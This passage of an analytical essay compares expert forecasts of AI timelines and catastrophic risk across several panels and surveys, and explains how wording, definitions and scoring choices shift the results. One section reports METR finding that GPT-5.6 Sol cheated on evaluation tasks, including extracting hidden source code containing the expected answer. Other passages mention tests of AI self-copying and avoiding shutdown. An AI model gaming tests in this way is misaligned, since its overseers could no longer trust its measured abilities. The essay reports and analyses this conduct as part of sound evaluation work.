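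| AI Impacts, occupations | Published AI researchers | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | Science continues undisrupted | 2098 |
| Metaculus, weakly general | Anyone who registers | One system passes four tests | None | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, general | Anyone who registers | One system passes four harder tests | None | October 2032 |
| AI Futures | Two of the group's forecasters | Automated Coder | Unclear at the time | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo), mid-2030 (Lifland) |

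If the minister averages the six dates, using LEAP's experts and Kokotajlo, she gets 2046. If she leaves out the answer about occupations, she gets 2036. Neither average estimates when any particular event will happen, because the six dates are not all for the same event. One person could consistently expect automated coders in 2028, a system that passes the harder Metaculus tests in 2032, and AI that outperforms strong professionals in 2050.

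Definitions don't explain all of the differences, though. The AI Impacts date is eight years earlier than LEAP's, even though its "every task" includes physical work, which LEAP leaves out. LEAP sets a higher standard of performance and also requires a commercial product and the panel's agreement, but it is hard to say whether these requirements make up for the difference in scope.

The gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project remains when the definitions are matched more closely. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) defines "strong AGI" as systems that can do virtually everything top humans can, faster and more cheaply. This is more demanding than LEAP's definition, yet three *AI 2027* authors gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for it, at least 15 years earlier than LEAP's median expert. In the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo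 and Lifland brought their dates for a similar milestone forward by about a year and a half.

### What the conditions do to a date

LEAP's median date of 2050 assumes that the panel agrees before 2100, so it leaves out the 20% chance that the panel does not. Someone who held exactly the median views would put the chance of arrival at 20% by 2039 (0.8 × 25%) and 40% by 2050, and it would pass 50% only in about 2057. Multiplying the medians of two questions gives only a rough idea of what the panel as a whole believes. Quoting 2050 without the condition therefore puts the experts' expected date about seven years too early.

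The AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) admits that the project had not made clear whether its forecasts allowed for government action to slow AI down. The supplementary materials implied that they did, but some of the forecasters had assumed that they did not. From that update on, the project's dates assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible. For a minister who might vote for restrictions, such a date is closer to an earliest plausible schedule than to a prediction.

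A decision-maker would do better to ask every group for the chance of one outcome by one date. LEAP's experts give about a 20% chance for non-physical work by 2039. The AI Impacts respondents must give less than 50% for every task by that date, since they reach 50% in 2042. She can then ask why the two answers still differ.

### One survey with dates decades apart

The largest gap in the table comes from a single survey, in which AI Impacts asks some respondents about tasks and others about occupations. This difference in wording has had a large effect on the answers for years.

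| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the best-known example, a 2023 survey with 2,778 respondents. The newest survey also shows the wording effect, though the gap has narrowed.

An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every occupation, or nearly every one. The date forecast for occupations should therefore be about the same as the date for tasks, or earlier, but it is decades later. Portfolio reports that the researchers who ran the survey don't know why the gap is so large. One possibility is that "every occupation" makes people think of a surgeon or a judge, while "every task" makes them think of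 tests that AI already passes.

The median forecast for tasks moved 19 years earlier between 2016 and 2024, from 2061 to 2042. In the latest survey, changing the question's wording shifts the answer almost three times as far as eight years of AI progress did. A minister who heard only the date for tasks might cancel her training scheme, but she might never consider doing so if she heard only the date from the other wording.

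The survey's occupations question asks when full automation will become feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it, so the time employers need to adopt AI should not account for the gap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) wrongly describes the question as requiring "economic deployment" as well as capability. Readers of that review could easily conclude that researchers expect a slow rollout.

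The form of the answer varies too. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), some respondents name the years by which the chance of an outcome will reach given levels, and others give the chance for fixed numbers of years ahead. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends against reporting a single median. For the 2023 results, it suggests saying that surveyed experts gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, with both wordings included. This range shows the spread better than a median does, but readers may not realise that much of the spread comes from how the organisers phrased the question.

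### When a panel forecasts its own opinion

LEAP has had a different problem with wording. For events that nobody can score objectively, it asks panelists to predict what the panel will later say. In an early wave, panelists estimated what percentage of the panel would choose each of three scenarios for AI progress by 2030 (slow, moderate and rapid) as the best match. The institute's report then presented the estimate for the rapid scenario as the probability that experts gave to rapid progress.

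*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* distinguishes the probability a panelist gives an outcome from the share of her colleagues she expects to choose it. Suppose a panelist is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 20% of her colleagues to call it rapid. Her correct answer to the survey is 20%, although she gives rapid progress no chance at all. The two percentages can be far apart in either direction. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected its wording after the criticism, according to the discussion below *Introducing LEAP*.

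The 2026 AGI question also depends on the panel's later opinion, though it asks how likely a majority of panelists are to agree that AGI has arrived, and when. A panelist who expects AGI in 2040, and expects her colleagues to argue about it for five years, should answer 2045. The institute's article also defines AGI in two ways. The main text uses the 90th-percentile professional as the threshold, while a footnote describes a system that outperforms "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Anyone who compares LEAP with another panel needs to find out which definition the panelists saw.

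A median also hides disagreement inside the panel. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that experts' own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts each account for roughly half of the variation in their forecasts. If each expert's forecast of a date had a standard deviation of ten years, for example, the experts' central estimates would also have a standard deviation of about ten years, and the pooled forecast would have one of about 14 years. A minister who consulted only one member of the panel would see only the ten-year spread and be too confident.

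### One AI model, three measurements

Many forecasts also rely on measurements of current AI, which contain their own assumptions. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the difficulty of a software task by how long it takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

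| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Outside the reliable range |

The middle interval is wide because discarding the attempts leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the lowest figure puts the model level with the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, while the highest is nearly seven working weeks.

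The choice matters a lot to anyone who extends the trend. In their first update of 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that time horizons double every 4 to 4.5 months. At that rate, going from 11.3 to 270 hours takes about 4.6 doublings, or at least a year and a half. Two forecasters who use the same test results and growth rate could still give dates that far apart.

Each figure suits a different question. An employer who wants to know how much work the model will do within the rules should count cheating as failure. Someone worried about hidden abilities has reason to look at the higher figures, but finding the answer key doesn't show that a model could do the task without cheating.

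METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond other leading systems, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared. METR also disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post, and said it had not changed any conclusions because of their review. Readers can therefore see how the result depends on the scoring rule, and that the overall judgment rests partly on evidence from the company whose model was being evaluated.

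### Changing the assumptions in a forecast

The AI Futures Project publishes its models, so a reader can do something similar with its forecasts. Its recent update includes a simple version based on coding uplift, which is how many times faster AI makes software engineers at the leading companies. The model assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If U is the uplift today, A is the uplift that counts as an Automated Coder, and D is the doubling time in months, then the wait is

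D · log₂((A − 1) / (U − 1))

Kokotajlo's central estimates are U = 2, A = 20 and D = 5. The figures below are calculated from the formula by changing one input at a time.

| Input | Months until Automated Coder |
|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's central estimates | 21 |
| Uplift today is 4, the average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | 13 |
| Uplift today is 1.04, roughly Kokotajlo's lower bound | 44 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
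| Automated Coder needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

This forecast depends most on today's uplift, which researchers can measure now. METR found a value between 1.04 and 1.2 but thought this was too low, because engineers who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part in the study. Company staff probably overestimate the help they get. A better measurement would improve the forecast more than further debate about the threshold.

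Even in the most pessimistic row, the Automated Coder is less than four years away. A forecaster who expects AGI around 2050 must therefore reject something other than these inputs. The main dispute seems to be over whether exponential growth will continue and whether automated coding will quickly lead to the automation of everything else.

Kokotajlo was struck that three methods, based on uplift, company revenue and METR's time horizons, gave nearly the same date. He called them independent, but he chose the inputs for all three. The update acknowledges that its forecasters may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing inputs. The methods' agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it appears, as it is when two experts share an assumption.

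The structure of a model can affect its forecast more than the data does. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), improvements to the model since April 2025 had moved the group's median for full coding automation by three to five years, more than new evidence had. In early 2026, Kokotajlo lowered from three years to one the time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a doubling time of four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

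### How the short-run forecasts turned out

Some of LEAP's predictions already have outcomes. In late 2025 the panel forecast the best AI score on the hard part of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute concluded that the median expert was "substantially underestimating" progress. It had found the same tendency among both experts and superforecasters in an earlier study of three other benchmarks.

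A reader of the institute's article pointed out in a comment that the set had only 15 problems, so a score of 33% means the model solved five. The best earlier models had each solved one, and together they had solved three. A model that typically solved 14% of such problems would solve five or more by luck about one time in 20, and the chance is higher for the best of several models. The forecast score was clearly too low, but ability may have improved less than the jump in scores suggests.

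The evidence on time horizons is less complete. When the spring 2026 survey opened on 20 April, the longest 80% time horizon (the length of task that a model completes four times out of five) was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3.1 hours, so most of the growth that experts had expected by December had already happened. The timing exaggerates the speed of that growth a little, because METR may measure a model some time after its release or skip it altogether, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns.

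The median expert also gave an even chance that an AI would reach eight hours at 80% success by 2030, while superforecasters said 2028. Going from 1.5 hours to eight takes about 2.4 doublings. With a doubling time of four months, AI would reach eight hours in early 2027. For it to take until the middle of 2030, the doubling time would have to be about 20 months. Experts may have good reasons to expect such a slowdown, but a decision-maker should ask what they are.

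People who follow the measurements closely have also underestimated AI capabilities. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), written by a METR employee, reports that the writer's 14 January forecasts for software engineering that year looked much too conservative within weeks.

The AI Futures Project instead overestimated the speed of progress. It estimates that AI has progressed at roughly 70% to 90% of the speed in its scenario *AI 2027*, depending on which measures it includes and how it combines them. In the scenario, China also consolidates its AI projects by mid-2026, which does not seem to have happened. The group graded itself and left some older predictions out of the latest evaluation, so an outside grader might reach a different figure.

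These scores are a reason to raise LEAP's near-term technical forecasts. It is much less clear how far they should move its 2050 forecast. The underestimates may not be separate pieces of evidence, because one period of faster AI development can raise scores on many benchmarks at once. A forecaster may also be wrong about test scores but right about how long it takes to get from good scores to replacing professionals.

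A past result helps the minister choose between two long-run views only if their supporters gave it different probabilities. High benchmark scores do little to settle the best-known public dispute about AI timelines, because both sides expect them.

### AI 2027 and "AI as Normal Technology"

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists who wrote the essay *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did. In July 2025 Kapoor, the AI researcher Nicholas Carlini and a co-author of *AI 2027* attended a two-day workshop meant to find strongly held disagreements about the near future. To their surprise, they found none. Kapoor, Narayanan, Carlini and three *AI 2027* co-authors then wrote the joint essay that defines strong AGI.

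Much of their agreement depends on that definition. All six agree that AI will be a fairly normal technology before strong AGI, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal at all. They also agree that most existing benchmarks will probably saturate within a few years, meaning AI will match or beat human experts on them. None would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They think strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029, though for the *AI 2027* authors this was a close call. They share several policy aims, such as more transparency from AI companies and more technical expertise in government.

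Their remaining disagreement is about what limits progress. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will improve very quickly once it automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan think that strong AGI can't be developed in a laboratory alone, because it needs repeated feedback from real use, which takes time. They also see a much larger gap between doing well on a benchmark and doing the job it is supposed to represent, and expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least 50 years.

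The exchange is encouraging but weak evidence that stating assumptions narrows disagreement. It removed an apparent conflict about the next few years and identified a crux for the years after that, but it didn't bring the long-run forecasts together. The participants had all chosen to take part, and nobody recorded their probabilities before and after. Some of the shared statements are also loose enough for people with very different forecasts to accept. For example, the authors "believe it is possible" that a certain list of benchmarks will saturate by 2027 or 2028, which someone could accept whether they thought the probability was 10% or 90%.

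The two sides' separate writings show how much they still disagree. The newsletter *AI as Normal Technology* explains why a middle ground between the two views is hard to find. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* argues against six of Kapoor and Narayanan's theses, including that advanced AI will spread slowly and that there are strict limits on how fast AI can progress.

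In the joint essay, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI starts to improve itself by automating AI research. The minister could therefore fund the first years of her training scheme and agree to review it if independent measurements show that this is happening.

She should also check whether the agreement still holds. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". The group uses "intelligence explosion" to mean the rapid growth in ability it expects when AI takes over AI research. If the title reflects the forecasters' medians, it is hard to reconcile with their statement a year earlier that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029.

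## Panels on the risks of AI

Knowing exactly when AI will match human workers would not tell a regulator how dangerous it will be. Panels' estimates of the danger can differ by a factor of more than a hundred. In a 2023 study, two groups spent eight weeks discussing with each other the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Afterwards, the median estimate was 20% in one group and 0.12% in the other.

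### The persuasion tournament

That study followed a larger one, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. In it, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered questions about threats to humanity. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages of deliberation, with incentives for accurate forecasts and for written reasons that improved other people's forecasts. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked soon enough to award prizes, the institute also tried bonuses for predicting what other participants would say.

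A catastrophe, in the tournament, meant the death of more than a tenth of humanity within five years.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe | 12% | 2.13% |
| AI causes human extinction | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), the groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war, and few participants changed their minds despite financial incentives. Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear weapons, which suggests that part of the disagreement was about how fragile the world is rather than about AI in particular.

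Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find the lack of movement puzzling if the participants were careful Bayesians, but less puzzling if people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. As evidence, they report that strong believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones, and overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts would be. The first finding need not indicate bias, since someone who expects the danger to arrive late and suddenly would make the same forecasts.

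The format may also have been at fault. Former participants, commenting below the announcement, recall waiting more than a week for feedback and working with a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Other commenters point out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. They also note that 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The gap between the two groups' medians therefore partly reflects who signed up and stayed.

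The same discussion covers a companion survey of the public, in which answers were about a million times lower when the institute asked for the chance of extinction as odds ("1 in so many") instead of as a percentage. An employee of the institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected by the wording, because they have firmer views or more practice with probabilities. That seems likely, but an effect a thousandth of the size would still far exceed the difference between the two groups.

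### Eight weeks of argument

Scott Alexander suggested in his Astral Codex Ten post *The Extinction Tournament* that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI, and that a couple of months of discussion alongside other questions was too little. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tested this explanation with an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, reported in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024).

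The researchers chose 11 sceptics from the tournament, nine of them superforecasters, who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1%. They also recruited 11 concerned participants, AI safety researchers and generalists whom they expected to put the chance of existential catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, recommended some of them. Because the researchers selected people for their disagreement, the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence about experts in general. The study is interesting as a test of whether the gap would close.

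An existential catastrophe meant either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes.

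| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small shift had little to do with the discussions. Six concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them did so because governments and the public had begun to take the risk seriously after GPT-4's release. Those three might have lowered their forecasts without taking part.

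At the end, each group could summarise the other's best arguments much as the other group put them. This is fairly good evidence that the groups understood each other's arguments, although a person can list an argument without seeing why others find it convincing.

Ignorance of the arguments may matter more among people who haven't spent weeks on them. Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025). ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's probability that AI will end in disaster.) Their answers fell into two clusters, one treating AI as a tool people can control and the other as an agent they may not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as resources and their own survival. The least concerned experts were the least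 familiar with such concepts.

Field infers that people who want to communicate about AI safety should start with the basic concepts. But the survey can't show whether unfamiliarity leads to scepticism or results from it, because experts who find the subject unconvincing have little reason to read about it. The sceptics in the 2023 study did read about it, and their estimates stayed near 0.1%. Experts who are unfamiliar with the concepts aren't necessarily indifferent to the risks, since 78% of Field's respondents agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

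### Looking for a crux before 2030

Rosenberg et al. and their participants came up with about 250 possible cruxes, mostly questions whose answers would be known by 2030. For the most promising cruxes, each participant estimated how likely the event in question was and how likely an existential catastrophe would be if that event happened.

A good crux in this sense must be reasonably likely to happen as well as important if it does. Suppose a concerned participant at 25% thinks that some event has a 20% chance, that it would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and that its absence would raise it to 29.7%. The two possibilities average out to her present 25%:

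0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% ≈ 25%

At least half of the participants in each group had a question that was roughly this informative or more so, but such questions seldom brought the groups closer to agreement. The question that did so most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average, or by about 5%. In the earlier example of Panels A and B, learning whether X holds removed the whole disagreement.

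This is partly arithmetic, because a person's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates she expects to hold later. A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can therefore expect at most a one in ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%. She can expect her estimate to change little on average and still change it a lot if something surprising happens.

The groups also differed on which evidence would change their minds. The most informative questions for the concerned group tended to be about alignment, meaning how well researchers can make AI pursue the goals they intend. For the sceptics, they tended to be about lethal technologies and demonstrations of AI seeking power. Near-term economic effects and many kinds of progress in AI capabilities take up much of the public debate, but neither group expected these to change its views much. The groups could also interpret the same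 question differently. If a test finds that an AI resists being shut down, a concerned participant may picture a system defying a powerful government, while a sceptic may picture one that meets the test's criteria on a technicality.

One of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. Rosenberg and colleagues think the more likely reason for this is that people expect trusted colleagues to change their minds only on good evidence. Even so, eleven people who watch one another this closely probably provide less information than eleven independent opinions would.

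### A slow world or a fast one

The two groups gave similar answers to some questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI will outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive fields by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. Rosenberg and colleagues also asked about a wider set of harms over the next thousand years: human extinction caused by AI, a halving of the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10. The median was 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned.

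This agreement shows less than it appears to, because the question now covered both a longer period and milder harms. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, about 2.3% would fall before 2100, nearly twenty times their 0.12% for existential catastrophe. So the longer period can't explain the whole change, and the sceptics must also expect milder harms, or later ones. Including milder harms without lengthening the period doesn't close the gap either. When the question was whether AI would kill more than 60% of humanity by 2100, the sceptics' median was still 1% and the other group's was 32%.

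The groups differ most clearly on how quickly they expect change. The median concerned participant expected AI to have displaced humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned tended to start from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both starting points reflect a choice of which past cases to compare with AI, not data about AI itself. This is much like the choice between fifty cases and five that separated Panels A and B.

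The groups also disagreed about who bears the burden of proof. Several sceptics argued that extinction would need many things to go wrong. A concerned participant argued that avoiding extinction would need many things to go right: "Non-extinction looks conjunctive." An invented example shows how much this choice matters. If a catastrophe needs five things to go wrong, each with a 40% chance given the ones before, its probability is 1%. If avoiding it needs five things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the probability of catastrophe is 41%. None of the individual probabilities sounds extreme, but the results differ because the default outcome is safety in the first case and catastrophe in the second.

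The sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated before they changed their views, while the concerned gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. How much proof to demand is partly a value judgment, so a regulator need not leave it to either group. Some sceptics would have supported action anyway. One considered both a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity dies "too damn high", and so saw no reason for policy to differ between them.

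### Who has been right so far

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions whose answers are now known. AI progress surprised both groups, but it surprised superforecasters more.

| What AI achieved | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
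| Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these results were separate pieces of evidence, they would favour the specialists by about 65 to 1, but they probably aren't separate, as with LEAP's benchmark forecasts. Elsewhere the specialists did worse. Their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 a kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, but the actual cost was $7.50. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

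The Forecasting Research Institute found that these scores don't help a regulator decide whose view of 2100 to trust, because accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-run risk. The specialists' better results on AI undermine one reason for low estimates, the expectation that AI will progress slowly, but they don't test the claim that a very capable AI would be dangerous.

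### The MIT Delphi study

A newer and larger panel considered a much shorter period. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi study of 24 kinds of AI risk with 272 experts from 37 countries. The rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they claimed to know about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163.

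For each risk, each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, over the five years to late 2030. They did this once assuming that organisations and governments add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts. Catastrophic harm could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democracy.

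| Risk | Mean chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With pragmatic measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

Without new measures, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome. With new measures, five were still above 10% and none was below 5%.

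These figures don't imply that disaster is nearly certain. If 18 independent risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. But one event could count under several headings. For example, an AI that helps someone build a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. Saeri and colleagues warn that they did not ask about the combined probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated.

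The definition of catastrophe causes more trouble. It sets thresholds of a million deaths or $100 billion in financial losses. At $10 million a life, close to the values US agencies use, a million deaths would count as a loss of $10 trillion, a hundred times the financial threshold. Single hurricanes have cost the United States more than $100 billion. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have imagined different kinds of harm. Two experts who both put the risk from false information at 13% might have meant different events, such as a market crash and the collapse of democracy.

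MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, states that most established frameworks for managing risk would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". That judgment is much easier to accept for a million deaths than for a loss of $100 billion, and the published figures don't separate the two. Saeri and colleagues describe the 10% line as a reference level for comparing risks, and note that small changes to the scale could move some risks across it.

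### Can the panels be compared?

MIT's 21.5% and the superforecasters' 2.13% differ in nearly every respect, so the gap between them doesn't show that experts have become ten times more worried since 2022.

| | Tournament | MIT Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | About 800 million deaths | A million deaths, $100 billion, or intangible harm |
| Deadline | 2100 | Late 2030 |
| Condition | None | No new measures against AI risks |
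| Summary of the answers | Median | Mean |
| Who answered | Specialists and superforecasters | Specialists, on risks in their own field |

The factors in the last two rows both tend to raise MIT's figures. A few high estimates can pull the mean far above the median, as in the Livermore earthquake study. Among the sceptics of 2023, the initial mean was five times the median. Saeri and colleagues accept that experts who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

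A fairer comparison uses forecasts for the same year. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasters in tournaments put the chance of the larger catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. To compare MIT's 21.5% with those figures, a reader would have to assume how quickly the probability falls as the death toll rises. If each tenfold increase in deaths makes an event three times less likely, 21.5% for a million deaths becomes 0.9% for 800 million, which is higher than any of the tournament figures. If each tenfold increase makes it ten times less likely, the result is 0.03%, which is well within their range. Both results are too high if some of the experts were thinking of financial losses or damage to democracy rather than deaths.

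The panels therefore neither confirm nor contradict each other, and the same person could consistently believe both MIT's figure and the superforecasters'. Saeri and colleagues suggest that adversarial collaboration might resolve what their Delphi study could not. But it changed participants' views little in 2023, so a better first step would be to ask both kinds of expert about the same event.

### Are the probabilities too unreliable to use?

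Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think that governments should not rely on such estimates. Their essay *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024) starts from the premise that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept even if they don't share its outlook. A forecaster's sincere belief is therefore not enough. A defender of the estimates can accept this and add that the government also owes reasons to people exposed to a danger.

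The essay then goes through three ways to justify a probability. The first is to count past cases, as a car insurer does. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI has no suitable reference class, because nothing like it has ever threatened humanity. Forecasters can reply that they routinely handle new events by combining several imperfect comparisons, but here the comparisons with slow technological change and with extinct mammals lead to answers more than a hundred times apart. That gap supports Narayanan and Kapoor's claim more than it supports the forecasters' reply.

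The second way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from asteroids because they understand how asteroids move. Nobody has a comparable theory of advanced AI. Instrumental convergence may be a good reason to worry, but it can't be used to calculate a probability.

That leaves personal judgment, which a good track record might support. Narayanan and Kapoor object that forecasters earned their records on other kinds of question, and that the usual scoring methods hardly penalise someone who exaggerates very small probabilities. Testing the tournament's estimates against events would also be slow. An observer would need to see about 112 comparable technologies come and go without an extinction before the evidence favoured a 0.38% chance of extinction over a 3% chance by 20 to 1. Short-run accuracy was also uncorrelated with long-run estimates,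 which suggests that track records offer little help in choosing between those estimates.

They also suspect that the estimates are too high, partly because people who think AI is enormously powerful are more likely to study it. The make-up of the tournament's expert group gives this some support. But superforecasters have erred in the opposite direction by badly underestimating AI progress, so it is hard to say which way the net bias goes.

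Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from these premises that governments should not base costly restrictions on the estimates and should prefer policies that make sense across a wide range of them. Ezra Karger, who helped run the tournament, gives a forecaster's reply in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. He observes that policymakers who debate AI already assume the risk is big enough to matter but rarely say what probability they start from. He wants to make those beliefs explicit, though he admits that experts and accurate forecasters might both be wrong.

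Others add that decision-makers who ignore the estimates are still betting on how large the risk is. Suppose a safety rule would do a thousandth as much harm as extinction, however one measures harm, and would remove a tenth of the extinction risk. The rule is worth adopting if the chance of extinction is above 1%, so it is worth adopting at the specialists' median estimate of 3% but not at the superforecasters' 0.38%. A regulator who rejects the rule because no estimate is reliable makes the same choice as one who believes the superforecasters. If the rule removed half of the risk, the threshold would fall to 0.2%, and the rule would be worth adopting at either median.

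This reply is sound, but it has a weakness. As Narayanan and Kapoor also argue, when the possible loss is enormous, even a tiny probability can justify almost any sacrifice, which gives great influence to whoever estimates the probability. A regulator can resist this by applying the same arithmetic to the rule itself, including the chance that it does serious harm.

The essay's premises are good grounds for refusing to justify an expensive measure with a single estimate. But they don't show, as the essay concludes, that a regulator can avoid relying on estimates, because she can't tell whether a policy makes sense across a wide range of them until she has decided how wide that range is.

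### Which panel for which decision

Each panel is useful to a regulator for a different purpose.

| Decision | Panel to consult | What to take from it |
|---|---|---|
| Which risks to work on over the next five years | MIT Delphi study | How risks compare on one scale, with and without new measures |
| When to tighten the rules | The adversarial collaboration | Test results that both sides said would change their estimates |
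| Whether to adopt a costly measure that is hard to reverse | Both groups in the tournament | Whether the measure is worth its cost at 0.38% as well as at 3% |
| How large a financial loss to prepare for | None of these | A reason to commission a panel that forecasts money alone |

The order of MIT's top five risks means very little, because their average severity ranged only from 3.44 to 3.49 on a five-point scale. Rankings also depend on who is asked. Overreliance on AI came twentieth for severity among the experts who rated it, but eighth when all the experts named their three greatest concerns. The drop from 17% to 7% for competition between developers or states suggests that experts think this risk responds well to policy, although each may have had a different policy in mind.

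For the second use, the regulator would need to define the test more precisely than the 2023 study did. "Avoids being shut down" could describe a program that rents servers for spare copies of itself or one that breaks into a guarded data centre, and the two groups would react differently to each. She should get both groups to agree on the wording, and on what each result would justify, before anyone runs the test.

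## Reporting disagreement to a decision-maker

Most decision-makers read a summary of the panels' discussions instead of attending them, and its writer chooses how much of the disagreement they see. When Panel A puts the chance of harm at 2% and Panel B puts it at 20%, the writer has at least five options.

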